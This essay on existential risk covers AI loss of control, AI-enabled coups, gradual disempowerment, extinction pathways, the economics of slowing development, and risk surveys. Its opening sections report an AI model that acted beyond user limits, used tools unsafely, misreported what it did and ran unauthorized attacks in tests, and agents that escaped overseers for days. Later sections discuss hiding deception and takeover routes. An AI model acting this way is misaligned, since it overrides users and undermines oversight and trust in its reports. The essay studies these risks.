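In September OpenAI cancelled the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become better at finishing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits that users set. It would continue without asking permission, sometimes used outside tools when this could be unsafe, and was less reliable in reporting what it had done.

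Britain's AI Security Institute had found something similar in GPT-6 Astra, the underlying model, which carried out unauthorized attacks in 29.2% of simulated test runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* adds that OpenAI's usual safeguards were off during these tests and that the model may have behaved differently because it recognized a simulation.

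Both findings fit the theory in one respect. Training a system to persist until it succeeds also seems to train it to treat limits as obstacles, and greater ability did not remove the problem. But a company found the fault before release and acted on it, so correction still works on systems of this kind. How long it will keep working depends on how well tests catch such faults. If 20 of every 100 candidate models would deceive their users and tests catch 90% of those, about 2% of the models that pass will be deceptive. If cleverer models hide their deception better and tests catch only half, the figure is about 11%.

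Training a model to stop deceiving people could make its deception harder to detect. OpenAI plans to keep the same base model and train it with rewards for correct behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. The AI researcher Paul Christiano warned in a Toronto lecture, reported by the Bulgarian news site Fakti, that agents penalized for cheating may learn to hide it better instead of stopping. A system trained this way could also come to treat the people who impose limits on it as obstacles. Christiano said he had no quantitative model of how likely this was to end in a takeover.

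### Taking power with machines that obey

The danger discussed so far is loss of control, which a United Nations scientific panel defines as a situation where people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Machines that obeyed perfectly could also be dangerous, because people could order them to do harm. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes people turning AI into a weapon as the other broad path that worries experts. Terrorists might use AI to help make a pathogen, but using AI to seize power is the misuse most likely to do permanent damage without killing everyone.

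A ruler who defies the public needs soldiers, police and officials, and they can refuse. In August 1991 hardliners in Moscow detained Mikhail Gorbachev and declared an emergency, but elite units refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this check by replacing people who could refuse with machines that obey a single leader. A developer might also build a secret loyalty into systems that a government or army later adopted. Or a small group might keep exclusive control of a system far better than anyone else's at strategy and hacking.

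Machine intelligence could cause an existential catastrophe by making a tyranny permanent. A dictatorship can weaken after the dictator dies, when successors quarrel or reform it, but machines could keep enforcing the dictator's wishes.

The case that a group could use machine intelligence to seize power rests on reasoning and history, because no one has yet done so. A seizure would require machines that can do most of what soldiers and officials do, including in the physical world, and rivals who lack comparable machines. These conditions are demanding, but a fast intelligence explosion could meet both by giving one group a large lead. Sam Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, one of the few companies that might be able to use AI this way. He told the UN Security Council in September that one company, person or country might use powerful AI to impose its interests on others, according to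 Rai in *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman*.

Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill other people than about AI killing all of humanity. These two risks call for partly different remedies. Research that makes machines more reliable at following orders lowers the risk of losing control of them, but it would also make them more useful for a coup, unless they were built to refuse some orders.

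### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a third route, with neither a rebellion nor a usurper. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, they argue, partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and take part. In the United States consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and pay for labour about 60%. People also steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but much of their influence comes simply from being needed. AI could erode it in stages:

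1. Firms that hand work and decisions to AI outcompete firms that insist on human oversight. People and companies then invest less in human skills, which speeds up the change.
2. As wages shrink, people have less to spend, and the economy responds less to what they want.
3. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens.
4. Firms use their growing wealth to influence laws and opinion in favour of further automation.

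Nobody has to intend the outcome, and every individual AI system might do exactly what its owner asked. It is a structural risk.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, perhaps through public payments, while nearly all economic activity comes to serve ends other than theirs. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and materials, which Kulveit and colleagues think could end in extinction. For example, a household might spend a fifth of its income on food and energy. If its income grew by 3% a year while competition raised food and energy prices by 10% a year, the same purchases would take its entire income in less than 25 years, even though that income would have doubled.

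The record so far counts against the claim that AI will displace human labour, since labour's share of American income has stayed near 60% for over a century, through electrification and computers. Proponents reply that earlier machines automated narrow tasks and left people to move into more complex ones, whereas AI could compete across nearly all mental work. Countries that live on oil revenue offer a partial test of whether states that don't depend on their citizens' work still give them a say. Many are autocracies that pay their citizens well and give them little say. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has stayed one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive oil wealth. The test is only partial because all these countries still need human soldiers and police.

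*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out their shared assumption that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. This assumption is a weak point because mass unemployment could bring unrest, or a government elected to stop the process, while people could still vote and strike. Kulveit and colleagues answer that economic power would by then be shaping politics and culture too, so people might find it hard to organize. Which effect would be stronger probably depends on how fast the change came.

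*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models the same route as people losing their jobs and becoming unable to afford to live. It recommends managing AI's integration into society and making sure that people's needs are met. Public payments would deal with the poverty but would do less about the loss of influence, because people who live on payments that nobody needs to make have little bargaining power.

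### Can current methods get that far?

All three routes assume machines well beyond today's. LeCun doubts that large language models, the systems behind chatbots and agents, can lead to human-level intelligence. He argues that a system trained mainly to predict text doesn't gain a proper model of the physical world or learn to plan in it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for years that such systems match patterns and fail on cases unlike their training data. If LeCun and Marcus are right, superintelligence needs ideas nobody has had yet, and researchers may learn little about it from the agents of 2026.

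Sceptics of current methods have a mixed record on timing. Marcus wrote in March 2022 that deep learning was "hitting a wall", a year before OpenAI released GPT-4, and systems have improved greatly since. The organized, days-long effort against Hugging Face is also hard to reconcile with the view that these systems can't plan at all. These sceptics object only to one method, and LeCun is himself working on machines that would understand the world and plan, with guardrails built into their objectives. The argument about wrong goals applies to those machines too, because somebody would have to specify the guardrails correctly.

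Skorburg (2026) argues in *Will AI Harm Us?* that agents are far more capable than they are reliable, and that for now this gap protects people against a sudden takeover. This is true if a takeover requires a long chain of successes, because an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps in a row. The gap offers much less protection where one success among many attempts is enough. If 700 agents each independently had a 1% chance of breaking into a system, at least one would almost certainly succeed. Skorburg expects the gap to close, and worries more about how people will reorganize their work around AI to close it.

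The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio and more than 100 other experts published in February, takes a middle position. It finds that current systems lack the capabilities to cause a lasting loss of control but are improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously, and that experts disagree widely about how likely such a loss is. It also notes that models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. The July attack, five months later, fits that assessment better than either extreme. The agents escaped their overseers' notice for days, which sceptics of current systems would hardly have predicted, but people recovered control without great difficulty.

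Yudkowsky and Soares would say that this recovery proves little, because methods that work on a system too weak to defeat humanity may fail on the first one strong enough to do so, and nobody would get a second try. Their argument holds if ability jumps abruptly. But if it grows in steps, each generation gives some evidence about the next, and the incidents of 2026 are the kind of evidence we would expect from gradual growth.

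### How hard would it be to kill everyone?

Even a hostile superintelligence would face the practical obstacles that make human extinction difficult to cause by any means. Michael Vermeer and two colleagues at RAND examined these obstacles in a 2025 study, which he summarizes in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. They started from the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They asked whether an AI system could cause extinction using three familiar threats, not whether it would try.

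If an AI system tried to kill everyone with nuclear weapons or ordinary climate change, some people would probably survive. Pathogens are a plausible threat, though a disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave about 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the population to recover. A combination of pathogens might come close to killing everyone, but the AI system would still have to deal with communities that isolated themselves. Deliberately releasing greenhouse gases much more potent than carbon dioxide could make the whole planet uninhabitable if nobody noticed and stopped their production.

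The team concluded that an AI system would need four things to cause human extinction: the objective of doing so, control over the physical systems involved, the ability to hide what it was doing and persuade people to help, and the ability to keep operating without human support. Vermeer says extinction would be immensely challenging to bring about, but he accepts that somebody could create a system with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

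However intelligent a machine was, it would need equipment and time to manufacture chemicals or reach remote islands. Accounts in which a clever enough machine simply wins leave this out. People can also take practical precautions, such as monitoring for new diseases and restricting the most potent greenhouse gases, that would help whatever the source of the danger.

The weakest of the four requirements is that the machine must have the objective of causing extinction. People have driven many species extinct without wanting to, mostly by taking over their habitat. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to do something similar, using the Earth's energy and materials for its own ends and killing people as a side effect. Vermeer's team also considered only tools that people already understand, and a superintelligence might invent others. This second objection is hard to assess because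 it could be made about any imagined opponent.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* disputes the assumption that the machine would be working secretly and against resistance. An AI system that had already taken control could order some people to kill others, or have weapons built under a false pretext, and it could take as long as it liked. This is persuasive about what would follow a takeover, but the machine would first have to take control, and the reply says less about how it could do so. The obstacles RAND describes would apply at that stage too, since a machine trying to gain control would need physical power, human help and secrecy.

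Vermeer's team also considered only extinction. If a few million people lived on under machines they could never again overrule, that could still be an existential catastrophe.

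## Would slowing or redirecting technology make humanity safer?

In 2002 Bostrom argued that technology creates the greatest existential risks, but that without it humanity would have no chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe. The second claim is true partly by definition, because he counts a permanent failure to develop technology as an existential catastrophe. For someone who rejects that definition, the possible need for advanced technology to deflect an asteroid is a weak reason to hurry, because natural extinction is very unlikely in any one century. The dangers people have already created are a better reason, because even if all research stopped tomorrow, there would still be more than 12,000 nuclear warheads and people would still know how to make dangerous pathogens.

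### What waiting costs

State risk accumulates as long as a condition lasts, as the risk of nuclear war does while large arsenals exist. Transition risk arises once, during the change from one condition to another, such as when somebody first switches on a superintelligence. Bostrom drew this distinction in 2014 but called the second kind "step risk".

Suppose that a new technology would end a state risk, and that waiting a century to introduce it costs 1% in accumulated state risk. Waiting then pays only if it lowers the transition risk by more than about one percentage point. More exactly, if s is the state risk during the wait, p the transition risk now and q the transition risk afterwards, waiting is safer when:

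(1 − s) × (1 − q) > 1 − p

| State risk during the wait | Transition risk now | Waiting pays if transition risk falls below |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 10% | 9.1% |
| 10% | 10% | 0%, so it can't pay |
| 10% | 20% | 11.1% |
| 10% | 50% | 44.4% |

The formula applies only if the technology would end the state risk immediately. If a superintelligence would do nothing to prevent nuclear war, delaying it would not increase people's exposure to that danger. Delay also reduces the transition risk only if somebody uses the time to make the technology safer. Meanwhile, the ingredients may get cheaper, so that more groups can attempt the transition.

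In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan applies the distinction between state risk and transition risk to AI month by month. In Gan's analysis, slowing down spreads the same gains in ability over more months, which adds state risk from the models already in use and leaves the transition risk unchanged. A pause removes the transition risk while it lasts, but the models in use stay dangerous. Either policy therefore depends on safety research to make the delay worthwhile.

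Gan's numerical scenario uses judgements from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Development at full speed takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. A regulator wants to keep the risk to about 1% a month and can allow at most 12 months of delay before a rival catches up. Without safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as this limit allows, so the research would have to halve the danger almost six times. With all of a laboratory's computing power on safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the research would take about 17 of the 30 months available. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as this, no policy could meet both limits. One feasible policy is to do safety research first and then develop the models at the original pace. It leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe even near the lowest productivity at which it works.

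Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so the gap between 75% and 8% is a weaker case for delay than it looks. The scenario is more useful for showing that this productivity matters than for predicting the result.

### Giving up the most dangerous technologies

Joy thought defences against genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robots would come too late and be at least as dangerous as the technologies. He concluded that the "only realistic alternative" was relinquishment, which means not developing the most dangerous technologies or pursuing some kinds of knowledge.

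His precedent was the United States' decision to give up biological weapons unilaterally. The reasoning was that these weapons would take enormous effort to create but would then be easy for hostile states and terrorists to copy. The Soviet Union's secret programme shows that a treaty doesn't guarantee compliance, but it doesn't refute that reasoning. If American research would mainly have helped the country's enemies, stopping made sense even if others cheated.

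The precedent is harder to apply to commercial technologies. Joy acknowledged that compliance gets harder to check the more forbidden work resembles legitimate work, and that companies would have to accept inspection on an unprecedented scale. Bostrom doubted that anyone could stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential. He also pointed out that only some bans are useful when enforcement is incomplete. A ban that stops 99% of the production of an ozone-destroying chemical solves most of the problem, but if a ban on self-copying machines stops 99 of the 100 groups that want to build them, the last group may still be able to destroy everything.

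Joy wanted to give up only some technologies, so his proposal needn't amount to the permanent stagnation that Bostrom counts as a catastrophe. A temporary ban is easier to defend than a permanent one, because people can lift it if they learn how to proceed safely.

### Building the defences first

Bostrom's alternative is differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. In biology, for example, governments would fund vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying work on biological weapons for as long as possible.

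The aim of slowing or redirecting technology is to shorten the period when an attack is possible but a defence isn't. Suppose a weapon will arrive in 20 years and the defence against it in 30, with a 2% risk each year in between. The total risk over those ten years is about 18%. If people delay the weapon by three years and bring the defence forward by three, the gap shrinks to four years and the risk to about 8%. This doesn't require preventing the weapon permanently, and a single country or charity could pay for the defensive work.

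It is hard to tell which technologies make people safer. Scientists could not agree on whether the H5N1 experiments did, and more obedient AI systems would be easier to control but also more useful in a coup. Bostrom regards work that helps attack and defence equally as neutral, unless a "responsible" country does it, which he considers an advantage. Every government will consider itself responsible, so governments could use this exception to justify an arms race. Some dangers may also have no good defence. Nobody could treat whole ecosystems for mirror bacteria, so most proposals for dealing with them involve restraint.

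### Growing out of danger

Another view is that faster growth makes humanity safer. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) start with a world where the risk each year depends only on the level of technology. If a dangerous stage has a risk of 0.2% a year and lasts a century, the total risk is about 18%. Getting through it in 50 years reduces the total to 9.5%. Stopping in the middle is the worst choice, because the yearly risk then continues until a catastrophe happens.

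This helps only if later stages are safer. To explain why they might be, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a planner who can give up consumption for safety:

C = A × x, and δ = k × A^α × x^β

A is the most that people could consume with the technology they have, x is the share of A they consume, and δ is the yearly risk. The constant k sets the scale, α determines how fast technology raises the risk, and β determines how fast sacrificing consumption lowers it. They assume that β is larger than α, so a society that kept its consumption fixed and spent all further growth on safety would become safer.

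The result also depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, but when γ is higher, each doubling adds less than the last and total welfare approaches a ceiling. A rich society then has little to gain from consuming more and a lot to lose by dying, so it spends more and more on safety. The yearly risk rises while people are poor and falls once they are rich, a pattern the paper calls an "existential risk Kuznets curve". If γ is 1 or less, the risk doesn't fall fast enough and catastrophe is eventually certain.

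In their illustration, the risk today is 0.1% a year, it peaks in about 25 years, and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. Jumping ten years ahead would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. They chose some of the inputs to make the graph clear, so these figures aren't forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) finds that the data are consistent with the broader prediction that richer societies put more weight on safety. In the December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically positive and may well be high.

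The model assumes that all technologies speed up together, including protective ones. In an example from the 2024 paper, safety improves on a timetable that growth doesn't affect, and faster growth turns a survivable future into certain catastrophe. Treaties might fit this example, since faster chips don't speed up diplomacy. The conclusion also weakens if the danger is transition risk. If each invention carries a fixed risk of disaster, making the same inventions sooner doesn't change the total risk, and if running several experiments at once is more dangerous than running them in sequence, acceleration can increase it. The model provides little support for a race to build AI, because such a race speeds up one technology far more than the rest.

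The planner is also wiser than any actual government. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's first draft, a commenter objects that countries, however rich, spend money on war and dangerous technology because they fear being conquered. This seems to me the most serious objection, since the Cold War arsenals belonged to two of the world's most powerful states. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds that if an AI system's values become fixed before anyone recognizes the risk, the extra safety spending may never happen.

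Jones reaches almost the opposite conclusion about AI from similar assumptions. In the basic model of Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, AI raises consumption by 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of extinction. Society can stop at any time, keep what it has gained and face no further risk. It should continue as long as:

(risk per year) × (value of a year of life) ≤ (growth per year)

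The value of a year of life is measured in years of consumption. In the United States it is about $250,000, or six times average consumption. Ten per cent growth divided by 1% risk is 10, so society should continue until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their consumption. How long that takes depends on γ:

| γ | Risk per year | Years of AI use | Increase in consumption | Total extinction risk |
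|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 1% | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 1 or 2 | 2% | 0 | none | 0% |

Jones says the yearly risks of 1% and 2% are made up. The results mainly show how much the best policy depends on the risk, since doubling it changes that policy from 40 years of AI to none. However, if AI also cured diseases and lengthened lives, people might reasonably accept a much larger risk, because they would be risking lives to save lives.

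A high γ makes people in both models care more about safety. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, this favors getting rich sooner, because the danger already exists and wealth pays for protection. Jones's model assumes that stopping is perfectly safe, so a high γ favors stopping. Neither assumption fits AI exactly, since current systems already carry some risk and more capable ones would add to it.

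Spending on safety is also an alternative to stopping development. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year would be justified in most of the cases he considers, even if one gives no weight to future generations.

### Does the danger ever end?

The time of perils hypothesis holds that humanity only has to get through a short dangerous stage. Thorstad argued in 2022 that its supporters had mostly asserted it without defending it strongly, although much of the case for reducing existential risk depends on it.

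Suppose the risk is 20% in every century. Humanity can then expect to survive about four more centuries. Removing all of this century's risk would add only one more, because the danger would return the next century. But if the risk were 20% this century and 0.1% in each later century, humanity could expect to survive about 800 centuries, and removing this century's risk would add 200. So people who believe the risk is high also need a reason to think it will fall. Otherwise, reducing it now would achieve much less than they hope.

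Trammell and Aschenbrenner give growing wealth as the reason. Thorstad criticized an earlier draft of their model, and they believe the current version answers his criticism. The current version does supply a mechanism, but only for societies that choose their policies well. Others expect safety to come from settling space or from a friendly superintelligence. Distance would protect a colony from a pathogen much better than from a hostile machine, and humanity would have to survive the creation of a superintelligence before it could rely on one.

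Thorstad is right that nobody has shown the danger will end. But his argument only reduces the value of safety work and does not make it small. If the risk had only a one in ten chance of falling to 0.1%, removing this century's risk would still add about 20 centuries on average.

### Should superintelligence come before nanotechnology?

In 2002 Bostrom wanted superintelligence to arrive before advanced nanotechnology. He argued that people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point anyway, and that a superintelligence could shorten the period between the first dangerous replicators and a defence against them. He thought nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer, though there might be an exception if the safest route to superintelligence was to copy human minds into computers, which nanotechnology would make much easier.

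Suppose that superintelligence carries a 10% risk and nanotechnology 5%, and that a superintelligence that turned out well would eliminate the risk from nanotechnology. The total risk is then 10% if superintelligence comes first and 14.5% if nanotechnology does. But if the extra time let people reduce the risk from superintelligence to below about 5.3%, nanotechnology should come first. Bostrom's argument for developing superintelligence first therefore depends on the assumption that delay would not make it much safer.

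That assumption looks weaker now. The attack on Hugging Face made it clear that developers are still learning how to keep AI agents within their instructions, and more time would probably help. There is also little need to arrange for AI to arrive before molecular nanotechnology, because it is already far ahead. Replicators are so far away that delaying superintelligence by ten years would add almost no risk from nanotechnology. Bostrom's reasoning still supports developing protective technologies first, but it is no longer a reason to hurry AI. His more recent work treats the timing as a trade-off, and Gan reports that in one of Bostrom's 2026 models a later pause can be more valuable than an early one.

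### From Asilomar to the pauses of 2026

Scientists have occasionally stopped work on a promising technology. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues asked researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria might spread disease. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to let most of the work resume, with stricter containment for riskier experiments and a continued halt to the most dangerous. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 and later relaxed them as experience suggested that the risk was lower than feared.

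The pause worked partly because it was short and gave researchers something specific to do, such as breeding bacteria that would struggle to survive outside a laboratory. It was also unusually easy because few laboratories could do the experiments, most depended on public money, and the biotechnology industry barely existed. Asilomar is good evidence that scientists can agree to wait several months, but it is little help in judging whether rival companies could do so with hundreds of billions of dollars at stake.

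AI companies have so far paused mostly by themselves and after something went wrong. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had stopped some of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and its *Path to Astra* says that its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. The same month, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. In September, according to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI halted further work with its most capable models after an agent got round restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

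In Gan's scenario, devoting all computing power to safety for two weeks would reduce the danger by about 10%. A short pause can be long enough to fix a particular fault, but not to do the research needed to make much more capable systems safe.

Competition gives companies a reason not to wait longer. In February Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over competitors. To address this problem, Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and then seeking international cooperation. He argued that slower progress could provide a year or two for safety work. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to the first step and Sam Altman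 promised that OpenAI would match it. Neither company can carry out the other two alone, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

Gan summarizes firmer limits proposed by the AI Futures Project, including a temporary pause, minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research, and a rule that companies do their AI research with models at least nine months old. Another option would let outside assessors cap the existential risk from each company at, for example, 1% a month. Even under that cap, a company that stayed at the limit for a year would create a risk of about 11%, and three such companies would together create a risk of about 30% if their risks were independent.

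The US government has opposed a compulsory slowdown. President Trump said in September that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", and on 29 September he promised never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. The same day he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord, with no legal force, on internal controls and outside auditors. The United States and China had also agreed that month to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents, but they did not agree to limit development. As of early October no American law or international agreement required the leading companies to slow down, so OpenAI could decide for itself when its safeguards were good enough for it to resume.

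## How large are these risks said to be, and how good are the estimates?

Whether a year's delay or a billion dollars of safety research is worthwhile depends on how likely the catastrophe is. Published estimates of the total risk by about 2100 range from 1% to 25%. These estimates address different questions, date from different times, and are all partly guesswork.

Participants at a conference on global risks in Oxford in July 2008 filled in an informal survey. Sandberg and Bostrom published the median answers in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (2008) and advised readers to treat them skeptically. Toby Ord's own estimates in *The Precipice* (2020) cover existential catastrophe, which is broader than extinction.

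In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. Its extinction questions also counted any outcome that left fewer than 5,000 people alive. Hadshar, writing with the institute, gives the superforecasters' median estimates for each hazard.

Much of the later polling covers only AI. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a Harvard audience's answers to nearly the same question. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit on existential security estimated the overall risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* gives a running forecast by users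 of Metaculus, a public prediction site.

| Who and when | Outcome and horizon | All causes | AI | Engineered pandemic | Nuclear war | Nanotechnology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford conference, 2008 (historical) | Human extinction before 2100 | 19% | 5% | 2% | 1% | 5% weapons, 0.5% accident |
| Ord, 2020 (historical) | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | 17% | 10% | 3.3% | 0.1% | Part of a 2% group |
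| Tournament experts, 2022 (historical) | Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 people left, by 2100 | 6% | 3% | – | 0.55% | – |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 (historical) | Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 people left, by 2100 | 1% | 0.38% | 0.01% | 0.074% | – |
| AI researchers, 2023 (historical) | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, no date | – | 5% | – | – | – |
| Summit attendees, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | – | – | – | – |
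| Harvard audience, published 2026 | The AI researchers' question, slightly reworded | – | 40–60% | – | – | – |
| Metaculus users, March 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction by 2100 | 5% | about 3% | – | – | – |

A dash means that nobody asked the question or that the source gives no figure. The historical rows record what people thought before the AI agents of 2025 and 2026 existed. The Metaculus forecast is a mean, and all the other figures except Ord's are medians. Means and medians can differ widely. The AI researchers' median was 5% but their mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high answers.

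### How nanotechnology lost its place

Bostrom's 2002 ranking put the misuse of nanotechnology first. In 2008, the Oxford participants rated nanotechnology weapons and superintelligent AI as equally likely to cause extinction (5% each), and engineered pandemics as considerably less likely. They gave nanotechnology weapons a 10% chance of killing a billion people, and AI a 5% chance. Since their AI estimate was the same for a billion deaths as for extinction, they apparently expected an AI disaster on that scale to kill everyone. For natural pandemics, they put the chance of a billion deaths at 5% and the chance of extinction at 0.05%.

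By 2020 nanotechnology no longer had a separate estimate. Ord grouped it with permanent dystopias, microbes brought back from other planets and a few other dangers, and put the risk from the whole group at 1 in 50. In Hadshar's account of the tournament, "nanobots" appear only as one way an AI system might kill people.

AI ranks first in every list since 2020 that compares it with other hazards, but the rank of engineered pandemics varies. Ord thought they were about 33 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe, whereas the superforecasters thought an engineered pathogen was about one-seventh as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. The superforecasters gave their pathogen estimate in a separate survey after the tournament, because the institute's funders worried that a longer discussion would spread dangerous ideas.

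Natural hazards rank low on every list. Ord put their combined risk at 1 in 10,000, and the superforecasters put the risk from natural hazards other than disease at 0.0043%. Both figures are well below the upper limit implied by humanity's record of survival.

### How people arrive at a number

Ord's figures are personal judgements, made after years of study and mostly rounded to the nearest power of ten. He warned that each could easily be three times too high or too low. When asked for an update, he gave no new numbers in *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, because none had changed enough. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine and with the last major arms treaty between the United States and Russia about to expire. He saw many changes affecting the risks from pandemics and AI, but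 no clear direction. Such rough figures can help people decide which hazard deserves more attention, but they can't show whether a treaty or a safety programme has reduced a risk by a third.

Another method is to break the catastrophe into steps. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this for AI systems that can plan and act strategically, looking ahead to 2070:

1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable (65%).
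2. People have strong incentives to build and use them (80%).
3. Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some systems in use do seek power in this way and cause, say, more than a trillion dollars of damage (65%).

Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. Their product is about 14%, and further steps reduce the chance of an existential catastrophe to about 5%. Carlsmith later raised that figure to above 10%.

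The breakdown lets a critic point to the step they reject, which a single overall guess does not. But modest errors build up. If all four probabilities were ten points higher, the product would be 25% instead of 14%, and if all were ten points lower, it would be 6%. Adding steps also lowers the result. Ten necessary steps at 90% each give only 35%, so someone who keeps adding steps and is reluctant to call any of them certain can make almost anything look unlikely. Listing many separate routes to the same disaster tends to make it look more likely, an effect psychologists call unpacking. Sandberg and Bostrom named it among the likely biases in their survey.

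In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried to make breakdowns more testable. They interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and drew up 75 questions about events whose outcomes would change people's estimates of the risk. It should be possible to answer some of these questions long before anyone knows whether humanity will go extinct.

Base rates, meaning how often similar things have happened before, work best for natural hazards. Astronomers have tracked about 95% of the asteroids more than a kilometre across, and put the chance that one hits the Earth in the next century at about 1 in 120,000. There is no agreed set of similar cases for AI. Comparing it with earlier inventions gives a much lower estimate than comparing it with the arrival of a more capable species.

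### A tournament that changed few minds

The tournament was the most careful attempt so far to improve on unaided guessing. From June to October 2022, participants made individual forecasts, discussed them in teams, wrote down their reasons and revised their figures. They could win money for accuracy and for arguments that helped others.

The organizers could not pay forecasters for accuracy on questions that won't be settled until 2100, and anyone who correctly predicted extinction could never collect. For the long-range questions, they therefore rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say. People who were better at this also tended to give lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth, the median forecast of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for experts, far below their groups' overall medians, though that fifth included only five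 experts. The superforecasters scored better mainly because they were good at predicting one another. Since many of them already knew each other, their scores may not reflect any insight into AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) reports that four months of argument changed few minds, even among the most active participants. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people look for evidence that confirms their views when results are unlikely to prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

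The tournament's format may also have kept participants from agreeing. Participants who commented on the announcement described slow written exchanges with large teams of mostly anonymous people. One recalled waiting more than a week for feedback, and by then he had forgotten his own reasoning. Another commenter reported that 51% of experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. So the tournament is good evidence that this kind of discussion doesn't produce agreement, but weaker evidence that nothing would.

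The disagreement wasn't mainly about when powerful AI would arrive. In a follow-up survey, participants had to assume that by 2070 cheap AI systems could fully replace human labour. The superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%, so the experts' figure was still six times as high. People who gave high figures for AI also tended to do so for pathogens and nuclear weapons. This could be because the dangers share causes, but it suggests that forecasters differ partly in how fragile they think the world is in general.

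### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) compares them with the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI, and the superforecasters had done so by more:

| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
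|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

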